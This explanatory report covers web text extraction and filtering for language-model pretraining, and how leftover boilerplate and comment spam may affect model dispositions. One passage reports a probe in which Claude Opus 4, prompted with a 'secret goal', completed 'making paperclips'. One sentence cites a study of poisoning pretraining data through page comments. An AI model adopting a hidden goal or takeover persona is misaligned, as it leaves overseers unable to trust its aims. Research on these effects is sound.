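# How boilerplate and comment spam in web training data affect language models' tone, persona and values

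## How web pages become training text

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Programs gather the pages, strip out the layout code and discard what looks useless, and people read at most a sample of the result. Besides its article, a web page contains menus, cookie notices, lists of links, and often comments from readers and spammers. Engineers call text outside a page's main content boilerplate and try to remove it, but some gets through. It is fairly easy to measure how much remains, but harder to measure how it affects the way a model talks and what it prefers.

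A page from an invented local paper, the *Millbrook Courier*, opens with a menu of eight entries (Home, News, Sport and so on). The headline, "Mill Bridge to close for eleven weeks", comes next, followed by an article of ten short paragraphs, about 400 words. Below the article is a recommendation widget, a block that lists other pages to read or products to buy. It has the heading "You may also like" and five headlines, including "Doctors beg seniors to stop eating this one vegetable". Three comments follow, each under its writer's name. One reader is glad of the repairs and another asks how to reach the clinic. The third comment is comment spam, posted only to promote a link: "I make $6,200 a month from home, see my profile!" The page ends with a four-line footer and has thirty-five lines in all.

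### Crawling and extraction

The crawler that fetches this page quite likely belongs to Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose free archive goes back to 2008 and supplies most open training collections. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl deliberately curates very little. It leaves hate speech in, for instance, so that people can study it. Cleaning is therefore left to whoever builds a training set, and it is a large job. Paris, Nagel and colleagues report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) that the August 2026 crawl alone collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks.

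Each crawl comes in several forms. WARC files hold the raw capture, including the page's full HTML, and WET files hold a plain-text version. For the August crawl, the compressed WET files total 5.84 tebibytes, against 84.78 for the compressed WARC files. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes WET files as holding only the "body text" of each page, but the conversion strips out code and images and leaves much more than the main text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a 15-trillion-token corpus from 96 crawls. They found too much boilerplate and menu text in the WET files, so they used the WARC files instead. The WET version of the *Courier* page would probably contain all thirty-five lines, with nothing to show where the article stops.

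Going back to the WARC files means running an extractor, a program that turns HTML into plain text and tries to keep only the main content, using cues such as tags and link density. *FLUX* (2026) reports that most large pipelines now start this way because it gives their builders more control over what stays. If the extractor removes the *Courier*'s menu and footer but leaves the widget and the comments, 23 lines go on to the next stage.

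### Filters and deduplication

The later stages are fairly similar across pipelines. *K2-V2* (2025), an open model's report, lists language identification, a check of web addresses, line-level cleaning, quality filtering of whole documents, removal of personal data and finally deduplication. The *Courier* page passes the early checks easily. A language classifier estimates the probability that the document is English (Penedo's team kept anything at 0.65 or above), and the page's 400 words of English would get it through even with a stray comment in another language. The address check compares only the page's own address with a blocklist, so it doesn't cover the site that the spammer wants to promote.

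A quality filter keeps or drops whole documents. The rules that Penedo and colleagues adopted include dropping a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% are shorter than thirty characters. On the *Courier* page, thirteen of the twenty-three remaining lines end in punctuation (57%), and only the widget's heading and the three commenters' names are short (17%), so the page passes. It would also have passed with the menu and footer still in place, with 37% of lines ending in punctuation and 46% short. If the menu had sixty lines instead of eight, however, 78% of the unextracted page's lines would be short, and the filter would drop the article along with the clutter. Because these rules measure proportions, boilerplate and comments attached to a long article pass the filter with it.

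Line-level rules remove smaller pieces of text, with odd results. C4, an older and widely used corpus, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark. On the *Courier* page, that rule would delete the widget and the headline but keep the spam, which ends in an exclamation mark. Penedo's team left the rule out because it removed around 30% of all tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher rule that drops any document containing common spam phrases, so one comment could get the whole article removed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested filters on pages whose comments an extractor had captured, and reports that 5.5% of those pages survived. The Mozilla Foundation complains more broadly that many of the filters used to make popular versions of Common Crawl target pornography or boilerplate and leave other troublesome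 text alone.

Deduplication, the removal of documents or passages that repeat others in the corpus, comes last. Exact deduplication catches only identical copies. Fuzzy deduplication catches near-copies, such as a syndicated story that two papers run under different headers. In the FineWeb version, software compares documents by their five-word sequences, using 14 groups of 8 hash values, and treats two documents as duplicates if any one group matches completely. If the documents share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of a match is

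1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. Two *Courier* articles on different subjects with the same widget underneath share only a few percent, so both stay, and so do both copies of the widget.

Ettinger and colleagues added a third step to catch repeated passages inside documents, since many documents still contained what they call "substantial boilerplate text". The step finds any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurs more than once and removes the extra copies. It cut 14% of all text by size. However, a six-line widget is perhaps 250 bytes long and the spam comment about 50, so either could appear word for word on ten thousand pages and stay on all of them, unless there were longer repeated passages close by on both sides.

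The counts for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, show roughly how severe the whole process is.

| Stage in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Address, quality and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

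About one document in twenty-six survives. Nearly all of the filtering removes whole documents, so the survival rate tells us little about how clean the text is within those that remain. The builders then repeated the documents with the best quality scores up to seven times, including any unwanted text still in them. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix.

### From training text to assistant

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is one exercise repeated trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a document and produces a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document of *n* tokens, the quantity to minimise is

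−[log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)]

Every token has the same weight in this sum. If the *Courier*'s article is 400 words long and the leftover text is 80, roughly a sixth of the model's training on this page consists of predicting clickbait and comments.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After a local news story, it may well produce "You may also like" and five headlines, because it has correctly learned what follows news stories on the web. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers use post-training, a later stage that trains it on conversations and preferences between answers. Post-training is comparatively short. For the largest Olmo 3 model, it took about nine days, compared with about 47 for pretraining and its follow-up stages.

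*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one account of how pretraining could affect the assistant's character. To predict what people write, a model has to represent those people, including their styles and aims, so pretraining leaves it able to simulate a huge range of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the author of a spam comment becomes one of the characters the model can simulate, but post-training may never select that character.

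Training text can also shape an assistant's persona more directly. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never trained on an example of such an answer. Marks and colleagues also describe starting a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a common motif in stories about AI takeover that post-training is very unlikely to have taught. Both cases are suggestive, but they involve text about AI systems, and a list of headlines under a news story about a bridge is much less related to anything an assistant is asked to be. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

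This leaves open how much boilerplate and comment spam reaches the training corpus, and whether it changes how the finished model tends to behave.

### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's output. Stability matters because instructions alone can change that output a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models five different persona prompts, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", and scored how well each of the 25 combinations matched a set of values. The prompt explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. Any effect of training text must fall within that 21%, along with the effects of every other difference between the models, including post-training.

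Tone is the manner of the wording, such as warm, curt, hostile or salesy. Persona is the character presented in the replies, including how the model describes itself. Preferences show in the options a model picks when it has to choose. Values are the standards behind its judgements and advice, and they should hold across many situations. These categories overlap, and one change in training could change several of them at once.

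Studies usually measure tone with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely a reader is to find a text rude or hateful. Many took their scores from Perspective API, an online service whose last day will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun those studies with the same classifier. Toxicity is also an imperfect measure for this subject, because a reply can read like an advertisement and still be polite.

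Researchers who study persona often give the model a personality questionnaire written for people. The trouble is that a model may lean toward one end of the scale whatever the item asks. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two things by comparing items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, let *F* be the average answer to items of the first kind and *R* the average answer to items of the second. Then

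trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2  and  bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. The same model would look anxious on a questionnaire with only worry items. Across 56 models, this bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models on a 300-item questionnaire, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. So if two models trained on different text get different questionnaire scores, the text may have changed only how readily they agree with the items.

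Forced choices, the common test of preferences, have a similar weakness. A researcher asks a model to choose between a safe lottery and a risky one, labelled A and B. If the risky lottery is always B, a model that tends to answer B will seem to favour risk, so Meyer and colleagues insist on including problems with the labels swapped.

Scenario tests are closer to what users encounter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues turned questionnaire items into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred to wait, but the model Grok 4 recommended booking. The models were told to commit to one action and answered in their own words, and a second model matched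 each answer to an action. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet in scenarios that divided the human annotators, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, makes a model's self-reports stable and coherent, but that they only weakly predict its behaviour. When a questionnaire and a scenario test give different results about a model's values, the scenario test deserves more weight.

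### Why benchmark scores do not settle it

Most studies of leftover boilerplate use benchmarks of ability rather than these instruments. The FineWeb comparison of WET files with extracted text was an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a training recipe and keeps the rest fixed. The models trained on extracted text had a higher average score on eight benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

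Such a score depends on whether the model favours the correct answer to a set question. Two models can both give the correct boiling point of ethanol, yet one may steer people toward a product when asked for advice. The gain could also have occurred without any change of character, because removing menus leaves room for more articles in a fixed number of training tokens. The comparison used base models, which have not yet been trained into the assistants people talk to. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only academic benchmarks and did no instruction tuning or alignment.

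Developers also use this kind of measure to choose training data. To set the proportions of the Olmo 3 data mix, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends and scored each by how much probability it gave to correct answers in mathematics, code and question answering. The scores did not measure tone, so they would not have revealed whether a blend also made the finished model a little pushier.

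## What text extractors remove and what they miss

An extractor has to identify a page's main content, usually from the HTML alone and in a fraction of a second. The extractors behind the large open corpora use quite different methods, so whether the *Courier*'s widget and comments are kept depends on which one a corpus builder picks. For widgets, this applies only to those written into a page's HTML, since the crawl mostly misses those that a script loads after the page opens.

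### How jusText classifies a block

jusText dates from 2011 and is the easiest to follow. It first cuts the page wherever a tag starts a new block on the screen, such as a paragraph, a heading, a list item or a table cell. For each block it then works out three numbers. One is the length in characters. Another is link density, the share of those characters that lie inside links. The last is stop-word density, the share of the block's words that appear on a list of the language's most common words, such as "the", "of" and "we". Sentences are full of these words and menus have hardly any, so this is a cheap way to tell prose from lists.

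The documentation of justext, a version of the program in the Rust language, gives the default thresholds. The program applies them in this order:

1. A block with a link density above 0.2 is *bad*.
2. A block of fewer than 70 characters is *bad* if it contains any link, and *short* if it contains none.
3. A longer block with a stop-word density of at least 0.32 is *good* if it has more than 200 characters, and *near-good* otherwise.
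4. If the stop-word density is between 0.30 and 0.32, the block is *near-good*. Below 0.30 it is *bad*.

A second stage labels the short and near-good blocks good or bad based on their neighbours, assuming that content and boilerplate both come in clusters. It labels a near-good block bad if the nearest good or bad block in each direction is bad, and good otherwise. A short block usually needs good text on both sides to be labelled good. The extractor outputs only the blocks labelled good.

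The *Courier*'s widget has a 17-character heading and five headlines, about 250 characters in all, and every headline is a link. If the program treats the widget as a single block, its link density is 233/250, or 0.93, and it fails the first test by a wide margin. But each headline is probably a list item, and so a block of its own. "Doctors beg seniors to stop eating this one vegetable" has 53 characters, all inside the link, which gives a density of 1. Either way, the program rejects the headlines before counting their stop words. As a separate block, the heading has no link, so the program first classifies it as short, then as bad because it has good text on only one side.

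Now suppose the reader who asks about the clinic had written 40 words: "My mother has an appointment at the clinic every Thursday and she cannot walk far. With the bridge closed, how are we supposed to get her there? Will the bus go round by the old road, or not at all?" The link density is 0, and about 25 of the words are common ones, a share of roughly 0.6, which is nearly twice the threshold. But the comment is 198 characters long and a good block needs more than 200, so the first stage classifies it as near-good.

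jusText then classifies the comment by its neighbours. The nearest block above it that is already classified is the widget's last headline, and below it come the spam and the footer. The comment therefore has bad text on both sides, so jusText deletes it. If the writer had added "Thanks." at the end, the comment would have had 206 characters, and jusText would have classified it as good regardless of its neighbours.

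Advertising and clickbait written as sentences get through in the same way, because jusText tests whether a block is prose. It removes the *Courier*'s spam comment, which is only 48 characters long. But if a spammer writes 250 characters of ordinary prose around a 30-character linked address, the link density is 0.11 and jusText classifies the comment as good. A widget entry that puts a 53-character linked headline and a 220-character unlinked teaser in one paragraph has a density of 0.19 and is also classified as good.

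According to turbohtml's migration guide, *From justext*, turbohtml scores only structure, so it classifies short text with many common words differently from jusText. Many reader comments fit that description.

### Trafilatura and Resiliparse

jusText has no notion of where on the page the article is. Trafilatura, the extractor behind the FineWeb corpus, looks for the part of the page that holds it, using path rules that match tags and their attributes. It can also fall back on more general programs, including jusText and Readability, the algorithm behind Firefox's reader view. In the source code of Trafilatura, the part that handles these fallbacks lists `aside`, `nav` and `footer` among the tags to strip. It also accepts jusText's version only if the text it would replace is at most three times as long. According to a note in the code, a looser limit let jusText wrongly replace longer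 extractions that were closer to the target.

Whether an extractor removes the *Courier*'s widget therefore depends partly on which tag the site's designer chose. It would probably be removed if it were in an `aside` tag, but could well stay if it were in a plain `div` inside the same container as the article. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes jusText as concentrating on full sentences and Trafilatura as also trying to capture lists, tables and comments. A setting controls whether Trafilatura includes comments. Resiliparse, the extractor used for the DCLM corpus, is built for speed and relies on simple rules about tags and text patterns.

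Li and colleagues ran the same Common Crawl pages through all three extractors and put each version through the same filters and deduplication. Only 39% of the surviving pages made it through under more than one extractor. For about a quarter of the sites with at least fifty surviving pages, 60% or more of those pages survived only under one particular extractor. Quality filters work only on the extracted text, so a long leftover menu can get a whole page dropped. The choice of extractor therefore also affects which sites a model learns from, although models trained on the three versions had similar scores on standard benchmarks.

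### Extraction with a small language model

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes MinerU-HTML, an extractor that replaces the hand-set thresholds with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version from the same laboratory in Shanghai.

MinerU-HTML deletes scripts, styling and tags such as `header` and `aside`, strips almost all attributes, and cuts the rest of the page into numbered blocks. It also shortens long paragraphs to their first 200 characters, which is enough to show what sort of text they are. In Dripper, these steps shrink the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960 before it reaches the language model. The model then labels each block "main" or "other". The software permits no other output, so the model cannot make up text, which a model that rewrites the page might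 do. The program then copies the "main" blocks in full from the original page.

Dripper's model learned the distinction from 986,442 pages labelled by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The labelling prompt puts "you may also like", "read more" and trending topics under "other". It also instructs DeepSeek-V3.2 to include all text written by users, apart from details such as usernames and dates. An extractor that has learned these rules should drop the *Courier*'s widget even if it has long unlinked teasers. It should also keep the comments, very possibly including the spam, because that is user-written text too.

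Running even a small model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much, so Ma and colleagues group pages that share a template, run the model on one page per group, and convert its labels into ordinary path rules for the others. They count about 1.2 billion groups among 300 billion pages, so the model has to label only 0.4% of the pages. But if it mistakes a widget for content on the sample page, the widgets on the group's other pages, 249 on average, probably get through as well.

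### How benchmarks mark the main content

To test an extractor, researchers need pages on which somebody has already marked the main content. CleanEval, a 2007 contest, was an early attempt to provide them. Its final set had 684 English and 653 Chinese pages. Twenty-three students cleaned them by hand, following a two-page set of guidelines, with one student assigned to each web page. The guidelines counted automated postings by spammers as boilerplate, along with menus and advertisements, but none of the nine competing systems tried to detect such postings. Spam often lacks the typical tags and link densities that help systems recognize menus.

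CleanEval's score was based on the number of word insertions and deletions needed to turn the program's output into the student's version, relative to the length of the file. Every page counted equally in the average, regardless of length. One page contained only the words "404 : Page Not Found", and the correct output was empty. A program that left those words in got 0 for the page instead of 100, while the same words at the end of a long article would hardly have lowered its score.

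WebMainBench, which Ma and colleagues built along with their extractor, has 7,887 pages. Nine in ten are a random sample from Common Crawl and the others come from popular sites. One annotator marked the content tag by tag, a second corrected the result and a senior inspector settled disagreements. Their rules count text that belongs to the article as content, including its abstract or reference list, but not a "related articles" sidebar. They also count text that people wrote for the page, including user comments, but not usernames or timestamps.

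The newest of the three, *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), contains 2,008 pages from 1,613 domains, sorted into seven types such as articles, forums and product pages. Foley collected the pages between September 2025 and March 2026, so they reflect current web design. Claude, a language model, drafted the reference text for each page, and other Claude models reviewed it in four passes. One person then checked the changes and made the final decisions. Because there was only one human annotator, we can't tell how often two people would have drawn the same boundaries between content and boilerplate. Foley also recorded short phrases that a correct extraction must include and phrases from the boilerplate that it must leave out.

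Most current benchmarks score an extractor by its overlap with the reference text. Let *E* be the amount of text the program extracts, *R* the amount in the reference and *M* the amount that matches. Then

precision = *M*/*E*,  recall = *M*/*R*

and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*M*/(*E* + *R*)

Leftover clutter lowers an extractor's precision, and missing content lowers its recall. WCXB counts single words in any order, while WebMainBench uses ROUGE-N F1 with *N* = 5, which counts sequences of five consecutive tokens. WebMainBench is stricter because one stray word in the middle of a sentence breaks up to four sequences, so scores from the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

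### Results by benchmark and page type

Ma and colleagues report WebMainBench scores of 81.82% for MinerU-HTML, 63.58% for Trafilatura and 62.33% for Resiliparse. On conversational pages such as forums, MinerU-HTML scored 76.71% and Trafilatura 57.50%. Liu and colleagues tested Dripper on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, with 7,809 pages, where it scored 87.79%. Replacing its small model with DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the score to 90.98%.

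MinerU-HTML's advantage over Trafilatura is much smaller on benchmarks made by other groups. Ma and colleagues measured 80.02% for MinerU-HTML and 78.33% for Trafilatura on a merged collection of older datasets that includes CleanEval, and on WCXB the scores are 82.7% and 79.1%. Part of the 18-point gap on WebMainBench is probably because the laboratory that wrote the benchmark's definition of content also trained its extractor on labels that follow much the same definition, while Trafilatura's developers had other aims.

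WCXB's results by page type come from its development set of 1,497 pages. A service page presents what a company offers, a collection is a shop's grid of products, and a listing is an index that summarizes each item.

| Page type | Pages | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Resiliparse | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 793 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Documentation | 91 | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
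| Service | 165 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| Forum | 113 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.758 | 0.575 |
| Collection | 117 | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.518 |
| Listing | 99 | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.620 | 0.550 |
| Product | 119 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.562 |

The extractor with the best overall score, rs-trafilatura, is Foley's own, and he used these same pages to develop it. It still scored 0.903 against Trafilatura's 0.841 on 511 pages held back until the end, so its lead is probably real.

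Foley considers article extraction largely solved. Extractors score much lower on other kinds of pages, and a simple fix is hard to find. Many programs, for example, treat class names related to comments as a sign of boilerplate. That works for clearing the comments from under a news story, but on a forum the comments are the content, so the program throws away the thread. On collection pages, extractors tend to keep too much, because filter panels and navigation sit among the product descriptions.

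### Leftover text behind a good score

An F1 score does not show which kind of mistake an extractor made. With the longer comment about the clinic, the *Courier*'s widget and comments come to about 100 words, and the reference text is the 400-word article alone. A program that extracts the article and all 100 extra words puts clickbait and spam into the training data. It has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. A program that extracts only the article but loses 80 words of it adds no clickbait or spam, and it gets the same F1, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.80.

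In WCXB, Resiliparse and Trafilatura have almost the same F1 on the development set (0.797 and 0.791), but Resiliparse has higher recall (0.863 against 0.793) and Trafilatura has higher precision (0.852 against 0.783). Resiliparse's output contained 22.8% of the forbidden phrases, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura's. Goose3, a very cautious extractor, included only 2.4%, but it also missed half of the phrases it should have kept. These percentages are more useful than F1 scores for studying boilerplate in training data. However, they count phrases, so they don't give the share of the extracted text that is boilerplate, and Foley does not break them down by whether the phrases came from menus, widgets or footers.

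Liu and colleagues found that html2text, which converts a page to text without trying to remove boilerplate, scored 60.42% on WebMainBench, only 3.6 points below Trafilatura's 64.02%. Its recall must be high enough to make up for most of the clutter it keeps. A corpus builder who looked only at these averages might conclude that extraction with Trafilatura hardly matters.

The score also depends on whether comments count as content, and sources disagree on that. WebMainBench's annotators kept them. Sketch Engine's *How to build a linguistically valuable corpus from the web*, written for people who study language, lists comments, reviews and discussions as unwanted text to be removed with jusText. On the *Courier* page, comments account for about 60 of the 100 extra words. A program that extracts only the article gets an F1 of 0.93 by WebMainBench's rule and 1 by Sketch Engine's, while a program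 that also extracts the comments gets 1 by WebMainBench's rule and 0.93 by Sketch Engine's.

A newer extractor described as cleaner may still keep low-quality comments. Ma and colleagues found that MinerU-HTML's documents were on average 1.16 times as long as Trafilatura's, and that a language model comparing pairs chose MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time. They interpret the extra text as mostly valuable content, but some of it is probably comments, which their rules count as content regardless of quality.

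None of these benchmarks scores recommendation widgets or article comments separately. L3S-GN1, an older set of 621 news pages, comes closer than most because it marks text at five levels of relevance instead of two. The best available figures for comments are in an appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper. They used a classifier to sort WebMainBench's pages by format, including comment section and spam, and computed ROUGE-N F1 for each format.

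| Extractor | News articles | Comment sections | Spam pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Trafilatura | 0.833 | 0.540 | 0.665 |
| jusText | 0.565 | 0.514 | 0.189 |
| html2text (no removal) | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.514 |

On comment sections, text with nothing removed scores higher than Trafilatura's or jusText's output, presumably because both delete comments that the annotators kept. These pages consist largely of comments, so the scores are weak evidence of how extractors handle a few comments below a news story. In the spam column, a high score means that the extractor accurately recovered the text of a spam page. jusText scores badly there, probably because it discards much of that text, which might be better for training data. Extractors separate a page's main text from its surroundings, so if the main text is spam, removing it is a job for the quality filter.

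Liu and colleagues also checked how often Dripper labels individual blocks correctly. Its average precision by block was 0.82, so roughly one in five of the blocks it kept was not main content, according to the annotators. They prefer to judge it by ROUGE-N, reasonably arguing that counting blocks gives a one-word button as much weight as a 2,000-word article. A few stray lines matter little to a person who wants the article, but a score weighted by length hardly registers a widget's short headlines, even if the same ones come through on every page of a site.

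## Training runs that changed only the extractor

Extraction benchmarks measure how much clutter gets through. To find out how that clutter affects a model, researchers compare training runs that differ only in the extractor. In the main published comparisons, the choice of extractor made a large difference to general ability only when one of the options was Common Crawl's barely cleaned WET text.

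### WET text against extracted text

Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on about 28 billion tokens each, taken either from WET files or from Trafilatura's output. They trained two models on each version, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores. The Trafilatura models did clearly better. The team did not deduplicate the data, and their only filter kept pages that a classifier labelled as English. The two versions therefore came from nearly the same pages and differed mainly in the text extracted from them, which makes this comparison cleaner than most later ones.

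However, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report by the same team, describes the experiment differently. By that account, both versions first went through quality filters and fuzzy deduplication, which left about 254 billion tokens of WET text and 200 billion of Trafilatura text from one 2019 crawl. The team looked at samples and found that many of the extra tokens in the WET version were boilerplate. If this account is accurate, the filters may also have kept different pages in each version.

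Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared WET text with the output of both Trafilatura and Resiliparse. They put all three versions through the same rule-based filters and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens of each. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks after rescaling each one so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. If *a* is the model's accuracy on a task and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, then

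score = 100 × (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

and a model that gets 40% of four-choice questions right scores 20. The Trafilatura model scored 24.5, the Resiliparse model 24.1 and the WET model 20.7.

Jeffrey Li also led the 2026 comparison of three extractors, which gives an idea of how much such scores vary by chance. For that comparison, Li and colleagues trained three models of the same size on each of two extractors' output, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the square root of 0.7² + 1.0². This is only a rough guide, because the filters and the exact set of tasks had changed by 2026. Still, the 3.8-point gap between Trafilatura and WET is about three times that standard deviation, while the 0.4-point gap between the two extractors could easily be chance.

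The 2024 team also measured about 900,000 pages, which averaged 2,824 tokens in WET form, 1,329 after Resiliparse and 1,179 after Trafilatura. In the examples the team printed, most of the difference is boilerplate, though extractors also lose some main text. One example is a Stack Exchange page with a question about dashes. In the WET version, the answer is followed by a recommendation widget called "Hot Network Questions", with two dozen headlines that include "Dating a Former Employee" and "How could we fake a moon landing now?" Both extractors removed the widget, but Resiliparse kept a line inviting the reader to browse other questions, and Trafilatura included the original question twice.

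At those average lengths, 28 billion tokens hold about 24 million pages of Trafilatura text but only 10 million pages of WET text. About 58% of the WET model's training tokens would be menus and other text that Trafilatura leaves out, so the model would learn from less than half as many articles. That could lower its score even if the menus did no harm in themselves. A fairer test would give the WET model extra tokens until it had trained on as many articles as the Trafilatura model, but both teams kept the number of tokens equal.

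### A gain from keeping more text

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their own extractor, MinerU-HTML, against Trafilatura. They ran both on the same two crawls from 2023, applied identical filters and deduplication, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens of each version. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 50.82% for the MinerU-HTML model and 49.74% for the Trafilatura model. Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report the same two averages and the same scores in each task category. The two papers almost certainly describe one experiment, so it should count only once.

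The gap of 1.08 points is about as large as the normal fluctuation in the scores. In consecutive tests late in training, the MinerU-HTML model's own score went from 50.43% to 49.61% and then to 50.64%. Ma and colleagues tested both models 15 times during training. The MinerU-HTML model led in 14 of those tests, by 0.06 to 1.87 points, and the Trafilatura model led by 0.04 points in the other, at 54.5 billion tokens. Over all 15 tests, the MinerU-HTML model's average lead was 0.66 points. A small real advantage seems likely because the same model led nearly every time, but all 15 tests come from the same two runs, and a second pair might have turned out differently.

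Even if the advantage is real, removing boilerplate probably doesn't explain it, because MinerU-HTML keeps more text than Trafilatura. After filtering, its corpus had 372 billion tokens, while Trafilatura's had 317 billion. The language model that compared pairs of extractions chose MinerU-HTML's version in 75–98% of cases where that version was longer, and Trafilatura's in 51–92% of cases where Trafilatura's was longer. This suggests that MinerU-HTML's main strength is recovering article text that Trafilatura drops. The benchmark results also fit this explanation, with a gain of 1.93 points on general knowledge but only 0.49 on reasoning and 0.35 on reading comprehension. The higher-scoring model may also have been trained on more reader comments, since MinerU-HTML is meant to keep them.

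The same team trained another model on FineWeb, whose text also comes from Trafilatura but went through different filters. This model scored 36.68% on reading comprehension, compared with 42.02% for the one trained on the team's own Trafilatura corpus. So the choice of pages and filters changed the score by more than five points, about fifteen times as much as changing the extractor did.

### Three extractors in one pipeline

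The 2026 study by Li and colleagues, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, is the most informative of the four. They used the same pipeline with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, ending with a classifier that kept the best-scoring 11% of pages. The first two score columns in the table show results for general language tasks on a revised version of CORE. The last column shows results for WikiTableQuestions, a test of reading tables, from separate training runs on a mix that included pages with tables.

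| Extractor | General tasks, 1.4 billion parameters | General tasks, 7 billion parameters | Questions about tables, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 28.5 | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 29.6 | 41.9 | 3.7 |
| jusText | 29.3 | 41.2 | 1.6 |

On general tasks, Resiliparse comes last with the small model and first with the large one. In the three repeated runs with the small model, Trafilatura averaged 28.6 (range 27.7 to 29.6) and Resiliparse averaged 28.3 (range 27.5 to 28.8). The team didn't have the resources to repeat the larger runs, so the order with the large model may also be due to chance.

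The lack of a winner is informative because the extractors leave very different amounts of boilerplate. In Foley's benchmark, Resiliparse let through more than three times as many unwanted phrases as Trafilatura. If that much extra boilerplate seriously damaged general ability, the models trained on Resiliparse's output should have scored consistently lower. However, the strict quality filter may have dropped the most cluttered pages, which would have made the difference between the training sets smaller.

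The results for tables are much clearer. Li and colleagues chose pages with useful tables before running any extractor, and made these pages 20% of the training mix. jusText generally deletes tables. Trafilatura turns them into Markdown, a simple text format, but can lose the cells' contents. On one page about a Pokémon, it kept a table's column headings but almost none of the moves listed under them. Resiliparse keeps the contents, separated by spaces, but sometimes runs columns together. A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1, so the pages were nearly useless with jusText.

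The results for code were similar. jusText tends to drop code blocks, probably because they contain few common words, and Trafilatura often removes the line breaks and indentation. When the team used pages with code in the last stage of a model's pretraining, the average score on a set of programming tasks was 25.0 with Resiliparse, 24.0 with Trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. A model trained without those pages scored 22.5, so the jusText versions were worse than ordinary web text.

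These differences come mostly from main content that an extractor loses or garbles, so a gain from a new extractor may not come from the menus it removes. MinerU-HTML, for example, also preserves tables and code far better than Trafilatura.

### Different extractors, different pages

In the 2026 study, only 39% of the surviving pages were kept under more than one extractor, so a Trafilatura model and a jusText model trained largely on different pages. Any difference between the models could come from the subjects and sites in each set.

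Long menus are one likely cause. In the 2024 measurements, the average WET page was 2.4 times as long as its Trafilatura version, yet Hugging Face's filtered WET corpus was only 1.27 times as large as the Trafilatura one. If pages in both samples were similar, the filters and deduplication kept about half as large a share of the WET text as of the Trafilatura text, presumably because many cluttered pages failed the rules. Boilerplate can also mislead a filter that learns from examples. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such a classifier may rely on text repeated across a site's pages instead of the main content.

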